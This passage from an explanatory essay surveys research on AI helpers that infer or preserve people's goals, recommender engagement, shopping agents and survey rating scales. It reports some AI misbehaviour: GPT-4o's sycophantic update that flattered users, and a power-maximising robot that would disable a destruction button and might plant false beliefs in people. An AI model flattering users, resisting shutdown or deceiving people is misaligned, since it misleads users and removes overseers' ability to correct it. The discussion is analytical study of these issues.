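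Du and colleagues also ran a study with 20 people playing Lunar Lander, a game in which the player lands a spacecraft between two flags. A copilot program could override the player's controls. Players landed successfully 17% of the time with an ordinary copilot, and 33% of the time when the copilot also got a small bonus for keeping the lander controllable. The bonus was based on how widely the lander's final positions varied when the program tried random actions, which is a rough proxy for empowerment. Both copilots also earned rewards for landing at the right site, although neither could see where it was, so this is not a pure test of help without goals. When Du and colleagues made the bonus too large, the copilot hovered and prevented the player from landing.

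Myers and colleagues compared their method with goal inference in Overcooked, the cooking game from the previous section. Their simulated cook imitated recorded human play.

| Kitchen | Effective empowerment | Reward inference | Du and colleagues' method | Random helper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
| Coordination Ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| Cramped Room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 | 69.3 |

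Effective empowerment gave the highest score in every kitchen. But the helper that inferred rewards was hardly better than a random one in two kitchens and much worse than random in the third, so the experiment shows only that effective empowerment beat one weak version of goal inference. Myers and colleagues also didn't test their helper with real people, and it had to see every action the cook took.

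Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, applied the idea to language models that suggest code as a programmer types. They cut off finished programs at random points and used a language model to estimate how predictable the following code was. They then trained the assistant to write the longest continuation whose probability stayed above a threshold. The assistant fills in the routine parts and leaves the next real decision to the programmer.

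In a study with 18 programmers, 14 preferred this assistant to an untrained one whose suggestions had a length limit. It made about 208 suggestions per person, compared with 333 from the untrained one, and the programmers accepted 8.1% of them, compared with 6.2%. They also deleted less of what they had accepted. The study used only two short programming problems, and it didn't include the other trained assistants that Ellis and colleagues had tested on simulated programmers. The method also comes close to inferring intentions, because it predicts what someone is about to type and helps only where that is fairly predictable, though it doesn't estimate what program they are trying to write.

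### When helping one person reduces another's control

In all these experiments, the AI had one person or team to help. If a robot is helping Ruth while Joan is also in the kitchen, it may clear Ruth's path by pushing a trolley into Joan's.

Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) studied this problem in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*. They call the person the assistant serves the *user* and the other person the *bystander*. They add up each person's effective empowerment over an episode, giving later steps less weight. *Bystander disempowerment* is the bystander's total with a reference assistant that acts at random, minus their total with the trained assistant.

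Their theorem concerns *tradeoff actions*, which give the user more control and the bystander less than the reference assistant would. Suppose each such action reduces the bystander's control by at least δ, the trained assistant takes η more of them than the reference assistant, and its other actions restore at most ε in total. If η × δ > ε, the bystander ends up with less control. For example, if the robot takes five extra tradeoff actions that each reduce Joan's control by 0.2 bits, and its other actions restore at most 0.6 bits, she loses at least 0.4 bits. The theorem mostly adds up losses and gains, and it doesn't predict how often an assistant will take tradeoff actions.

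To measure that, Yang and colleagues generated 400 random layouts of a 5 × 5 grid with walls, boxes, a user and a bystander. They trained one assistant to maximise the user's empowerment and another to infer the user's goal and act on it. Neither objective included the bystander. The table shows how often the bystander lost control.

| What the assistant could do | Maximising the user's empowerment | Inferring the user's goal |
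|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box from anywhere | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander for three steps | 27% | 96% |

The definition counts any loss, however small, so an assistant that was as likely to help the bystander as to harm them would score about 50%. Most of these figures are near that. The clearest results are in the last row, where greater ability to act made harm much more common with the goal-inferring assistant and less common with the other. Yang and colleagues suggest that the goal-inferring assistant froze the bystander because it treated their movements as noise that interfered with the user's goal. When the other assistant calculated the user's empowerment, it already assumed that the bystander would move at random, so it had less reason to stop them.

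Whether the assistant counts as disempowering the bystander also depends on what it is compared with. In some layouts the bystander started out trapped in a corner, and the assistant left them there because freeing them did nothing for the user. A random assistant would sometimes have freed them by accidentally moving the box. Because the definition uses a random assistant as the baseline, it counts leaving the bystander trapped as disempowerment, although many people would call it a failure to help.

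### Whose control counts for more

The obvious remedy is to include both people in the assistant's objective. Yang and colleagues tried adding the bystander's empowerment to the user's, with equal weights. Of 106 layouts in which the original assistant had disempowered the bystander, the new objective increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% and made no significant difference in the rest. But the user reached fewer goals. They note that nothing establishes the correct weights.

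This is the problem Joan had when she ordered breakfast. If moving a box would increase Ruth's control by 1 bit and reduce Joan's by 0.6 bits, the robot has to decide how much Joan's control counts relative to Ruth's, and it can't determine that from anything it observes.

Measuring control in bits doesn't solve the problem, even though a bit, unlike a unit of utility, is the same quantity for everyone. One bit could be Ruth's choice between two teas or Joan's choice between staying in the flat and leaving it. The number of bits also depends on which outcomes the robot's designers treat as different. If its model distinguishes sixteen kinds of tea but only one kind of toast, tea drinkers will have more control by this measure than they would say they have.

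### Agents that weigh their effects on others

A helper can also consider other people's goals without knowing exactly what they are. In *Be Considerate* (Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2021), the agent has its own task and a probability distribution over what others might value. *Being Considerate as a Pathway Towards Pluralistic Alignment for Agentic AI* (2024) illustrates the approach with a robot chef in a student kitchen that cleans up after cooking and leaves some milk for the next person.

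When the agent finishes its task in state s, it receives an extra reward of α × F(s), where α is a *caring coefficient*. Each V below is one possibility for how good each state is for somebody else. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues consider several versions of F, including these:

- the expected value for others, Σ P(V) × V(s)
- the worst case, or the smallest V(s) among the possibilities
- a version that penalises harm but gives no credit for improvements, Σ P(V) × min(V(s), V(s₀)), where s₀ is the state at the start

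In one of their examples, several agents will each want to play with a doll, and the first has to decide where to leave it. If it maximises the expected value, it leaves the doll near most of the others. If it optimises for the worst case, it minimises the distance for whoever is furthest away. Under the third version, it leaves the doll where it found it, because moving it would make one of them worse off.

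They also tested different caring coefficients in a simulated workshop. Two agents each had to build a box, and both needed the only key to do it.

| Caring coefficient α | First agent's reward | Second agent's reward | What the first agent does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1/90 | −24 | −123 | Leaves with the key |
| Between 1/90 and 1 | −25 | −33 | Returns the key on its way out |
| Above 1 | −33 | −25 | Lets the other agent use the key first |

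Returning the key lowers the first agent's reward by 1 and raises the second's by 90, so even a very small caring coefficient makes it worthwhile. Letting the other agent go first lowers the first agent's reward by 8 and raises the second's by 8, so it is worthwhile only if the first agent gives the second's reward more weight than its own. Because the gain from returning the key is so much larger than the loss, the first agent can decide to return it without comparing the two precisely.

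The method does not specify where the probabilities come from. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues also acknowledge that different agents' rewards may be on very different scales. They suggest that caring coefficients could correct for this, but say the right ones may be hard to find. This is the normalisation problem again, and it arises even though the agent never settles on anyone's goal.

### Adding up many people's power

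Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, designed an objective for an AI that affects many people. It measures how well each person could achieve each of a wide range of possible goals, and it penalises inequality between people. In a later version, Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, derived the formulas from a list of axioms. One person's power is

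I = log₂ Σ C(g)^ζ

where C(g) is the probability that the person would reach goal g if they had it, reduced for delay. The exponent ζ is above 1, so reliable options count for more. With ζ = 2, two certain outcomes are worth 1 bit, while four outcomes that each succeed half the time are worth nothing, because 4 × ¼ = 1 and log₂ 1 = 0. The power of a whole group is

P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξI)

where the sum runs over people, and a higher ξ gives more weight to those with the least power.

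Suppose a robot can arrange the kitchen in three ways, which give Ruth and Joan different numbers of options that are certain to work.

| Plan | Ruth's options | Joan's options | Total options | Total bits | P with ξ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 1 | 21 | 4.32 | −0.07 |
| 2 | 12 | 2 | 14 | 4.58 | 0.78 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 | 8 | 4.00 | 1.00 |

The first plan scores best if we count options, the second if we add up bits, and the third if we use the measure that penalises inequality. All three measures start from the same facts about what each person could do, so choosing between them is an ethical decision.

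Heitzig and Potham acknowledge this and set ξ to protect people with few options. With ξ = 1, the robot can't raise P by taking away one person's last choice between two options, however many options it gives one other person who already has two. But with two other people, the same trade raises P if each of them goes from two options to more than four. The 2026 paper proves that a given ξ rules out such a trade with up to 2^ξ − 1 others, so protecting one person against the gains of a million others would take a ξ of about 20.

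To use the measure, the robot still needs a list of possible goals, which the designers choose, and a model of how Ruth would behave for each one, though it doesn't need to know which goal she has. That model is her planner, including how consistent she is. The only experiment in the 2025 paper used a small simulated grid in which a locked door separated a person from part of the space. In all five training runs, the robot learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and step aside.

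### When more options don't help

People sometimes choose to have fewer options. Myers and colleagues give the example of a couple who have a child and can then travel to fewer places on holiday. A helper that maximised the couple's options might try to stop them from having the child.

Heitzig and Potham answer a narrower objection, which is that too many options can overwhelm people. If Ruth is Boltzmann-rational, she makes more mistakes when the menu is longer. With k options, one of which she wants, she picks the right one with probability e^β / (e^β + k − 1). Her power is greatest when

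k ≈ (e^β − 1) / (ζ − 1)

With β = 2 and ζ = 2, the best menu has about six drinks. A menu of twenty would give Ruth hardly more power than a menu of two. This explains why a helper might shorten the menu, but only because Ruth makes mistakes. It doesn't help the couple, who know what they are giving up.

Heitzig and Potham expect that their robot would give someone the means to hurt themselves only if it predicted that the person probably wouldn't use them, because an injury would reduce that person's power later. They haven't analysed this formally. Their measure of power also counts harm only as lost power, so it gives no weight to pain that leaves a person's options unchanged.

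The robot doesn't guess what people want, so it has a reason to follow orders and to check them. Suppose Ruth gives the wrong order 10% of the time. Her chance of getting what she wants, discounted by 1% for each step of delay, is 0.89 if the robot obeys at once and 0.96 if it first asks her to confirm. Asking her to confirm a second time would bring the 0.96 down slightly.

Some of the robot's other incentives are worse. It would usually let people pause it but would disable a button that destroyed it, because people would then lose its help permanently. It might also give people false beliefs about one another if this helped those people reach their goals. Heitzig and Potham say it is unclear whether such behaviour is undesirable, since it would occur only where it increased their measure of people's power, but a person who had been deceived would have reason to doubt that measure.

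Du and colleagues suggest combining this approach with goal inference, as do Heitzig and Potham, whose robot starts by giving every possible goal equal weight, then shifts weight towards the goals that a person's behaviour supports. It acts like an ordinary assistant if it learns quickly and keeps more options open if it learns slowly. Owen could put the kettle on because Ruth usually wants tea, but leave the coffee tin where she can reach it.

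## Records from deployed systems that guess what users want

In most of the experiments so far, researchers knew what people wanted because they had assigned the goals themselves. Companies that run social media feeds and chatbots have millions of real users with something at stake, and a record of what those users clicked on, rated or bought. But they have no independent measure of what the users wanted, so a system can serve people worse while its clicks, ratings or sales go up.

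### Clicks, replies and what people say they want

Users of Twitter, now called X, write about 400 million posts a day, but each user reads only a few hundred, according to *Designing social media content recommendation algorithms for societal good*. The company wants to keep users entertained, but that aim is too broad for a program to use when choosing which post to show next. The program needs something it can predict for each post, usually *engagement*, which means actions such as liking, replying to or lingering over the post.

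In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (2025), Milli, Carroll and colleagues tested whether Twitter's engagement-based ranking gives people what they want. In February 2023, they recruited 806 American Twitter users. For each user, they collected the first ten tweets the ranking would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. Participants saw both sets mixed in random order and reported how each tweet made them feel and whether they wanted to see tweets like it. Some took part up to four times, which produced 1,730 sets of answers.

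The chronological feed helps separate the effect of the ranking from people's choices about whom to follow. The averages below come from Milli and colleagues' 2023 preprint.

| | Chronological | Ranked by engagement |
|---|---|---|
| Rating of all tweets, from −1 (don't want) to 1 (want) | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| Rating of political tweets only | 0.52 | 0.47 |
| Tweets hostile to the other political side | 8.5% | 11.6% |
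| Anger the author expressed, from 0 to 4 | 0.35 | 0.55 |
| Anger the reader felt, from 0 to 4 | 0.31 | 0.41 |

Twitter's own experiments had shown that people spend more time on the site with the engagement-based feed. Yet participants rated its tweets only 0.02 higher overall than the chronological feed's, and they liked its political tweets less. The engagement-based ranking made readers angrier but also slightly happier.

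Milli and colleagues then simulated a third feed from the ten tweets each person had rated highest out of roughly twenty. Its tweets were happier, less angry, less partisan and less hostile than those in the engagement-based feed. But almost all of the drop in partisanship and hostility came from showing fewer tweets from the other political side and less hostility towards the reader's own side. Hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. When they broke ties between equally rated tweets by dropping the hostile ones, hostility fell sharply and people didn't see more of their own side.

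Nobody used this third feed, and a real platform would choose from far more than twenty tweets. People's ratings may also be wrong, as the experiments on self-report showed, so when their answers and clicks differ, we can't tell from the difference alone which to trust.

Some kinds of engagement seem to be better evidence of what users want than others. In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) studied 715 American users of X in the autumn of 2024. They compared how much each person cared about 19 basic values, such as caring and tradition, with the values a language model identified in posts. Users' values correlated at 0.30 with the values in posts from accounts they followed, but at −0.15 with the values the ranking promoted. The mismatch was larger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04), and in a replication the figure for Republicans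 was slightly positive.

The posts people liked and reposted matched their values fairly well, with correlations between 0.22 and 0.41. For replies, the correlation was −0.07 for Democrats and 0.06 for Republicans, probably because people often reply to disagree. When ranking posts, X has given a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. If Ruth argues with a post that attacks cyclists, X may therefore show her more attacks on cyclists, which she will also argue with.

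Epstein and colleagues didn't test whether replies cause the mismatch, and their engagement data contained only 961 actions by 149 people. A person's values also don't fully predict what they want from a feed, since someone who cares deeply about nature may open X to follow football.

### How more use can mean less satisfaction

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) models a user with inconsistent preferences. An impulsive part of her keeps scrolling as long as the content is tempting. A reflective part decides whether to open the app and takes over when the temptation stops. The company in the model wants to make her better off, as her reflective part would judge it, but it can only observe what she does.

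A simplified example with invented numbers shows what can go wrong. Suppose the first post Ruth sees gives her the day's news, which is worth 6 to her. The other posts are worth nothing, and every post, including the first, takes time worth 0.5 to read. After each post, an impulse makes her read another with probability *p*. Otherwise her reflective part takes over and she stops. She therefore reads 1/(1 − *p*) posts on average.

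| Chance that a post keeps her scrolling | Posts per visit | Value of the visit to Ruth |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 5 | 6 − 2.5 = 3.5 |
| 90% | 10 | 6 − 5 = 1 |
| 95% | 20 | 6 − 10 = −4 |

As the posts get more tempting, her use of the app doubles twice, but each visit becomes worth less to her. In the last row, she would be better off not opening the app. Once she realises this, she deletes it, and her use drops from 20 posts a visit to none. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, some changes likewise raise engagement steadily until users abruptly quit.

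Engagement can also rise because a feed has improved. If the first post were worth 12 to Ruth instead of 6, a visit of ten posts would be worth 7 to her instead of 1. The company would record ten posts in both cases, so the length of the visit doesn't show how much good it did her. Kleinberg and colleagues find that whether more engagement makes users happier depends on how the content changes.

The model shows that this can happen, but not how often. Milli and colleagues' results fit the model, since people spent more time on a feed whose tweets they barely preferred. But the researchers surveyed people about individual tweets and didn't measure whether anyone regretted the time they spent.

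### A chatbot update that users liked

A chatbot's developer can ask users directly whether they liked a reply. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, that made the model noticeably more *sycophantic*, or eager to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April and began withdrawing it on 28 April.

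When OpenAI trains a model with reinforcement learning, it combines several reward signals, such as whether a reply is correct, helpful and safe. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this signal, combined with other changes, weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Suppose an honest reply scores 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.5 on the thumbs signal, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If only the primary signal counts, training favours the honest reply. If the two signals have equal weight, the honest reply scores 0.65 and the flattering one 0.75, so training favours flattery. This happens whenever the thumbs signal has more than a third of the weight. A signal that is useful for catching bad replies can therefore still do harm when it has too much weight.

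Before releasing the update, OpenAI ran its standard tests, which generally gave good results, but none of the tests it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. It also gave the update to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. That trial measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between pairs of replies, and usage. A model trained to get more approval should do well on such measures, so good results couldn't show that the approval was deserved.

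Some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, but the company went with the favourable figures over their impressions. It later called this the wrong decision and said it would let such impressions block a release in future. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a post on OpenAI's community forum, quotes the company's earlier statement that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". For example, a user can press thumbs-up a few seconds after ChatGPT praises her business plan, long before she finds out whether the plan works.

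This account comes from OpenAI itself, which describes its explanation as an early assessment. Because OpenAI changed several things at once, we can't tell how much of the sycophancy came from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The episode is better evidence of how well the pre-release checks worked, because OpenAI released the model with favourable results from those checks and withdrew it within days.

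### Instructions as evidence of what people value

OpenAI already had a written policy against sycophancy in its Model Spec, which OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes as the company's formal framework for model behaviour. On 29 October 2026, the company reorganised the Model Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026) makes faithfulness to human intent the foundation, which means that models should serve what people value, within firm boundaries and under human oversight, and should treat instructions as ordinarily the clearest signal of what people value.

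On this view, an instruction is strong evidence of a person's goal but is not the goal itself. Suppose Ruth tells a chatbot to make her letter to the landlord as harsh as possible. Her goal is probably to get the heating repaired. A model that used only the instruction would add every possible threat. One that also considered her goal might write a harsh letter and point out that one of the threats could weaken her case. But it could also go too far and write a polite letter because it inferred that this would serve her better. The word "ordinarily" allows exceptions, so the model has to judge whether a given case is one.

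Instructions have one advantage over thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings as evidence of what a user wants. Ruth gives her first instruction before she has seen a reply, so flattery can't have influenced it. The advantage shrinks in a long conversation, where each instruction may depend on what the model said earlier.

OpenAI says it made the change because more capable models need judgement in situations their instructions don't cover. The Model Spec describes how OpenAI wants its models to behave, but the GPT-4o update showed that a model can depart from it.

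### Agents that buy and sell for people

An agent that spends someone's money has to act on its guess about what that person wants. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a trial of such agents in December 2025. The company gave 69 of its employees $100 each to spend in a market for their second-hand belongings. Its model Claude interviewed each of them for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and how their agent should negotiate. The agents then bargained with one another without consulting the people they represented.

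The agents made 186 deals worth just over 4,000 dollars, and people handed over the goods. Participants were broadly satisfied, and 46% said they would pay for such a service. One participant's agent bought him the same snowboard he already owned. Anthropic found it uncanny that the agent had modelled his taste so accurately. But his taste didn't show what he still needed, and the agent couldn't ask him about either once trading had started.

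Anthropic also ran the market three more times without exchanging any goods. In two of these runs, it gave each person an even chance of being represented by Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, instead of Claude Opus 4.5, its strongest model at the time. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more on average than Haiku as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. These differences are large compared with the median price of $12. The same buyer paid $65 for a broken bicycle when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did.

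People didn't seem to notice when they had the weaker agent. They rated the fairness of each deal from 1 (unfair to one side) to 7 (unfair to the other), and the ratings averaged 4.05 for Opus and 4.06 for Haiku. An average near 4 doesn't mean that the individual deals seemed fair, because a 1 and a 7 also average 4. Participants also ranked the results of all four runs without knowing which model had represented them. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred the Opus result and 11 preferred the Haiku result.

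With so few people, a split of 17 to 11 could easily be chance, though some people may have noticed a difference. Those who preferred Haiku's results weren't necessarily mistaken, since someone might reasonably prefer a book he wants at a poor price to a lamp he doesn't want at a good one. Anthropic could measure prices but had no independent measure of how much people wanted what they got. The participants were also volunteers from Anthropic, which makes the agents, so other people might have been harder to please.

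Tests with invented customers avoid the measurement problem, because the researchers decide what each customer wants. Roberts (2026), in *AI agents went shopping for TVs and laptops*, reports that the payments company Visa sent 22 AI agents shopping for a television, a laptop and a hair appliance. Another AI agent played each customer, with a list of needs, such as a 30-day return window, and volunteered only some of them. The shopping agents had to draw out the rest and then buy something suitable, and they succeeded about 57% of the time. The best two, from Google and Meta, each succeeded 82% of the time, compared with 76% for a Claude agent and 64% for an OpenAI agent. Each agent made only 15 trips, so the gap between 82% and 76% amounts to about one trip.

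Simulated shoppers may not behave like real ones. *LLM Agent Meets Agentic AI* (2025) compared people using a shopping assistant with AI agents imitating them. The two groups had conversations of similar length but chose different products. Duplicates made up 45% of the agents' choices and 23% of the people's. An assistant that does well with simulated shoppers might therefore do worse with real ones, whose tastes vary more.

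Agents can also choose badly when they know exactly what the customer needs. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), from Microsoft and Arizona State University, describes a simulated market in which agents bought meals and building work for invented customers. A customer's gain was the value of the purchase minus the price paid. The value was twice the items' average price if the purchase met all of the customer's needs, and zero if it missed any. Suppose Ruth wants a dish that costs 11 dollars on average, at a restaurant with outdoor seating. If her agent orders it for 10 dollars at a suitable restaurant, she gains 22 − 10 = 12 dollars. If the restaurant has no outdoor seating, she loses 10 dollars. A real customer would probably still get some value from the meal.

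When the agents received the three best-matching businesses for each request, some of them came close to the best possible result. When they had to search for themselves, they did worse with longer lists of results. Going from three results to a hundred reduced customers' total gains by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on its minimal reasoning setting and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. All the models also strongly favoured the first offer they received, so responding quickly gave a business 10 to 30 times as much advantage as offering better quality. A real customer would find this hard to notice, because she would see the meal that arrived but not the better offer that came a moment later. These models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may search better.

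People can protect themselves by approving each decision, but this can also reduce how much they benefit from the AI. In *Choose Your Agent*, Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026) had 243 people trade coloured chips in groups of three, with each person's values for the chips assigned in advance. In one game an AI adviser suggested trades, in another an AI coach commented on the player's own proposals, and in a third players could let an AI delegate trade for them. Of the participants, 44% liked the adviser best and only 19% the delegate. Groups made significantly larger total gains only when they had access to the delegate. The AI's proposals were better than people's own in all three games, but people often changed or ignored them when they had the adviser or the coach.

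Overruling the AI in the chip game tended to cost the group money because everyone's values were known numbers. The agents in Anthropic's market had only a short interview to work from, and a chance to say no would have helped the man with two snowboards.

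## Surveys that test whether people's ratings can be compared

When Joan ordered breakfast, she needed to know how much one unit on Owen's scale counts relative to one unit on Ruth's, and she couldn't work this out from theory or from their choices. Surveys might help. Governments ask people to rate their happiness in whole numbers, and AI developers ask people to rate chatbots' answers. Joan could likewise ask Ruth and Owen to rate each breakfast, and she could compare the numbers if everyone used such scales in the same way. But Owen's 7 out of 10 may describe the same feeling as Ruth's 5.

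A person's *reporting function* is the rule by which they turn a feeling into a number. According to the Happier Lives Institute's *The comparability of subjective scales*, we can take ratings at face value only if everyone has the same reporting function and it is linear, meaning that each extra point stands for the same increase in feeling.

### Asking everyone to rate the same thing

Researchers can learn how people use a scale by asking them all to rate the same thing. King, Murray and colleagues (2004), in *Enhancing the Validity and Cross-cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research*, did this with *anchoring vignettes*, short descriptions of invented people. Since every respondent reads the same descriptions, any variation in the ratings shows that respondents use the scale differently.

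Suppose a survey asks how easily people move around, and describes Anna, who climbs stairs slowly, and Tom, who needs a walking stick on level ground.

| | Own rating | Rating of Anna | Rating of Tom |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Owen** | 7 | 8 | 5 |
| **Ruth** | 6 | 5 | 3 |

Owen rates himself higher than Ruth rates herself, but he places himself between Anna and Tom, while Ruth places herself above both. If they both picture Anna and Tom in the same way, Ruth is more mobile than Owen. King and colleagues offer a simple method that recodes ratings in this way, as well as a statistical model.

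The method assumes that people rate the invented cases by the same standard as they rate themselves, and that everyone understands the descriptions in the same way. *Promises and Pitfalls of Anchoring Vignettes in Health Survey Research* tested both assumptions on widely used health vignettes, with 52,388 people in ten countries and another 4,528 in the US Health and Retirement Study. The evidence for the first was encouraging, but the second failed substantially, both between countries and between social classes. Vignettes are therefore least reliable where researchers most need them, in comparing people from different backgrounds.

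### Calibrating with circles

In *Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Self-Reported Well-Being*, Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues (2023) tried to avoid this problem with pictures. For example, they asked people to rate how dark a circle was on the same slider from 0 to 100 that they used to rate their own lives. The main sample was 3,358 American workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk. Each worker answered 33 questions about their well-being and 18 *calibration questions*, nine with pictures and nine with vignettes.

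People who gave the pictures higher ratings also tended to rate their own lives higher, though the correlation was only 0.12. The darkness of a circle has nothing to do with how someone's life is going, so this suggests that some people generally give higher numbers than others. The correlation for vignettes was 0.39, perhaps partly because people filled in the descriptions with their own circumstances.

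Benjamin and colleagues describe each person's habits with two numbers. The *shifter* is how many points higher or lower than average the person tends to rate things. The *stretcher* is how widely the person spreads their ratings. Leaving out random error,

rating = 60 + shifter + stretcher × (common-scale rating − 60)

The common-scale rating is what the average respondent would report in the same state. A person's stretcher multiplies the distance between that rating and a fixed point, roughly 60, and their shifter moves the result up or down. The shifter had a standard deviation of about 8 points, and 95% of stretchers lay between 0.4 and 1.6. With a shifter of zero, a state that the average person would rate 80 gets a 68 from someone with a stretcher of 0.4 and a 92 from someone with a stretcher of 1.6.

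Only the stretchers matter to Joan, because she has to compare a gain with a loss. Suppose Ruth rates breakfast with tea 90 and breakfast with coffee 50, while Owen rates the toast 70 and the kippers 50. Ruth's ratings differ by 40 points and Owen's by 20. If her stretcher is 1.6 and his is 0.4, the stakes on the common scale are 40/1.6 = 25 for her and 20/0.4 = 50 for him, so Owen has twice as much at stake as Ruth.

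The method is too imprecise to use on two people. Even with 18 calibration questions, the typical standard error of a person's stretcher was 0.27. If the estimate for Owen were one standard error too low, Joan would calculate that he had about 150 points at stake on a 100-point scale, and if it were one standard error too high, she would get 30. Benjamin and colleagues therefore correct averages and other statistics for whole groups, not individual ratings. Joan can't guess the stretchers from her friends' ages or incomes either, because demographic characteristics explained only 14% of the variation in stretchers and 7% of the variation in shifters.

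To check the method, they asked people to rate their own height from 0 to 100 and to report it in feet and inches. The two answers should match perfectly if people differ only in how they use the scale. The correction raised the agreement from 0.49 to 0.85 for height and from 0.40 to 0.91 for weight, where 1 is a perfect match. Part of that improvement comes from the correction also removing random error in the ratings.

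Calibration hardly changed the links between life satisfaction and characteristics such as income and marriage, but it did change several of the links with anxiety. It also cut the estimated variance of well-being by more than half. About four fifths of that reduction came from removing random error, and the rest from removing differences in scale use.

The correction also misses some differences. Only about three fifths of the variation in scale use was shared across different kinds of question, so someone may rate circles strictly but friendships generously. Kaiser (2026), commenting on the study, asks whether its results would hold in other cultures and in traditional surveys.

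A person's use of a scale can also change over time. Prati and Senik (2026) compared Americans' ratings of their current lives with their ratings of their past ones in *Is It Possible to Raise National Happiness?* After correcting for changes in how people interpreted the scale, they found that American well-being rose substantially between the 1950s and the early 2000s, although happiness ratings stayed flat over that period.

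### Ratings and later decisions

Ratings that predict what people do are unlikely to be mostly arbitrary. Kaiser and Oswald (2022), in *The scientific value of numerical measures of human feelings*, tested whether ratings do this, using about 700,000 observations of tens of thousands of people in three countries over four decades. The lower people rated their job, partner or neighbourhood, the more likely they were to leave it later, and people who rated their health lower were more likely to end up in hospital. These relationships were close to linear. A single rating also predicted more than a set of economic and social variables combined. Workers who rated their job satisfaction 6 out of 7 had a 10% chance of quitting, according to Scientific American's *How People Rate Pizza, Jobs and Relationships Is Surprisingly Predictive*.

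This is good evidence that the ratings carry information, but weaker evidence that the same rating means the same thing for two people. Even if half of all workers rated their jobs one point higher than the other half would for the same feeling, quitting could still fall steadily as ratings rose. Quitting also depends on whether workers can afford it, so one with savings may leave a job she only mildly dislikes, while one with debts may stay in a job he hates.

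### Stretching the happiness scale

Suppose everyone uses a scale in the same way, but nobody knows how far apart its points are. Bond and Lang (2019) argue in *The Sad Truth about Happiness Scales* that researchers then usually can't tell which of two groups is happier on average. The invented example below compares two towns of ten people each.

| | Town A | Town B |
|---|---|---|
| Not too happy | 1 | 4 |
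| Pretty happy | 7 | 2 |
| Very happy | 2 | 4 |
| Average if the answers count as 1, 2 and 3 | 2.1 | 2.0 |
| Average if the answers count as 1, 2 and 5 | 2.5 | 2.8 |

Both ways of scoring keep the answers in the same order, but Town A comes out happier under one and Town B under the other. Town B comes out happier when the step from "pretty" to "very" happy is more than 1.5 times the step below it. If Town A had also had at least as many very happy people as Town B, no scoring that kept the answers in order could have put Town B ahead.

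Bond and Lang argue that in large samples, some way of stretching the happiness scale will almost always reverse which of two groups ranks as happier, because each answer covers a range of feelings and the groups' distributions nearly always cross somewhere. They also re-examined nine well-known topics in happiness research, including the dip in middle age and the effects of marriage, children and disability. They could not establish any of the findings without assuming something about how happiness is distributed.

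In *Measuring the Unmeasurable?*, Kaiser and Lepinteur (2026) give the most thorough reply by estimating how much stretching is realistic. British and American adults rated their life satisfaction from 0 to 10, then placed the eleven numbers along a line to show how far apart they had understood them to be. Kaiser and Lepinteur scored each person's spacing from 0, for equal steps, to 1, for a single step that covers the whole scale. The average was 0.17 among the 883 people who passed the checks, and most of Kaiser and Lepinteur's estimates from other methods were between 0.12 and 0.17. In the example of the two towns, reversing the result requires a score just above 0.20, with the stretching at the top of the scale.

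They then recalculated more than 28,000 published estimates from 73 economics papers on well-being. Stretching the rating scale could reverse the direction of about 60% of the results, but a plausible amount of stretching could reverse only about 25%. Precise estimates and those from natural experiments were less likely to reverse.

The relative sizes of effects were much less reliable. Even plausible stretching of the scale substantially changed the estimate of how much income would make up for being unemployed. This matters for Joan because she already knows that Ruth prefers tea and Owen prefers toast, and needs to compare the sizes of the two effects. Such comparisons depend most on the spacing of the scale.

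Kaiser and Lepinteur also describe two ways around the problem. People answer faster when their feelings are further from the border between two answers, so response times contain information about how feelings vary among people who give the same answer. Researchers can also compare medians, because stretching the scale can't reverse their order. The median person in both towns is pretty happy, whatever numbers the answers stand for. But medians ignore how strongly the rest feel, so relying on them would not help the minority of students who badly needed to hear about Pell Grants.

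Some people don't use the whole scale. Barrington-Leigh (2024) found that some respondents round to a few favourite numbers, and that education predicts who does this, as does income to a lesser extent. Researchers who ignore this rounding underestimate how much money adds to life satisfaction.

### Ratings of AI answers

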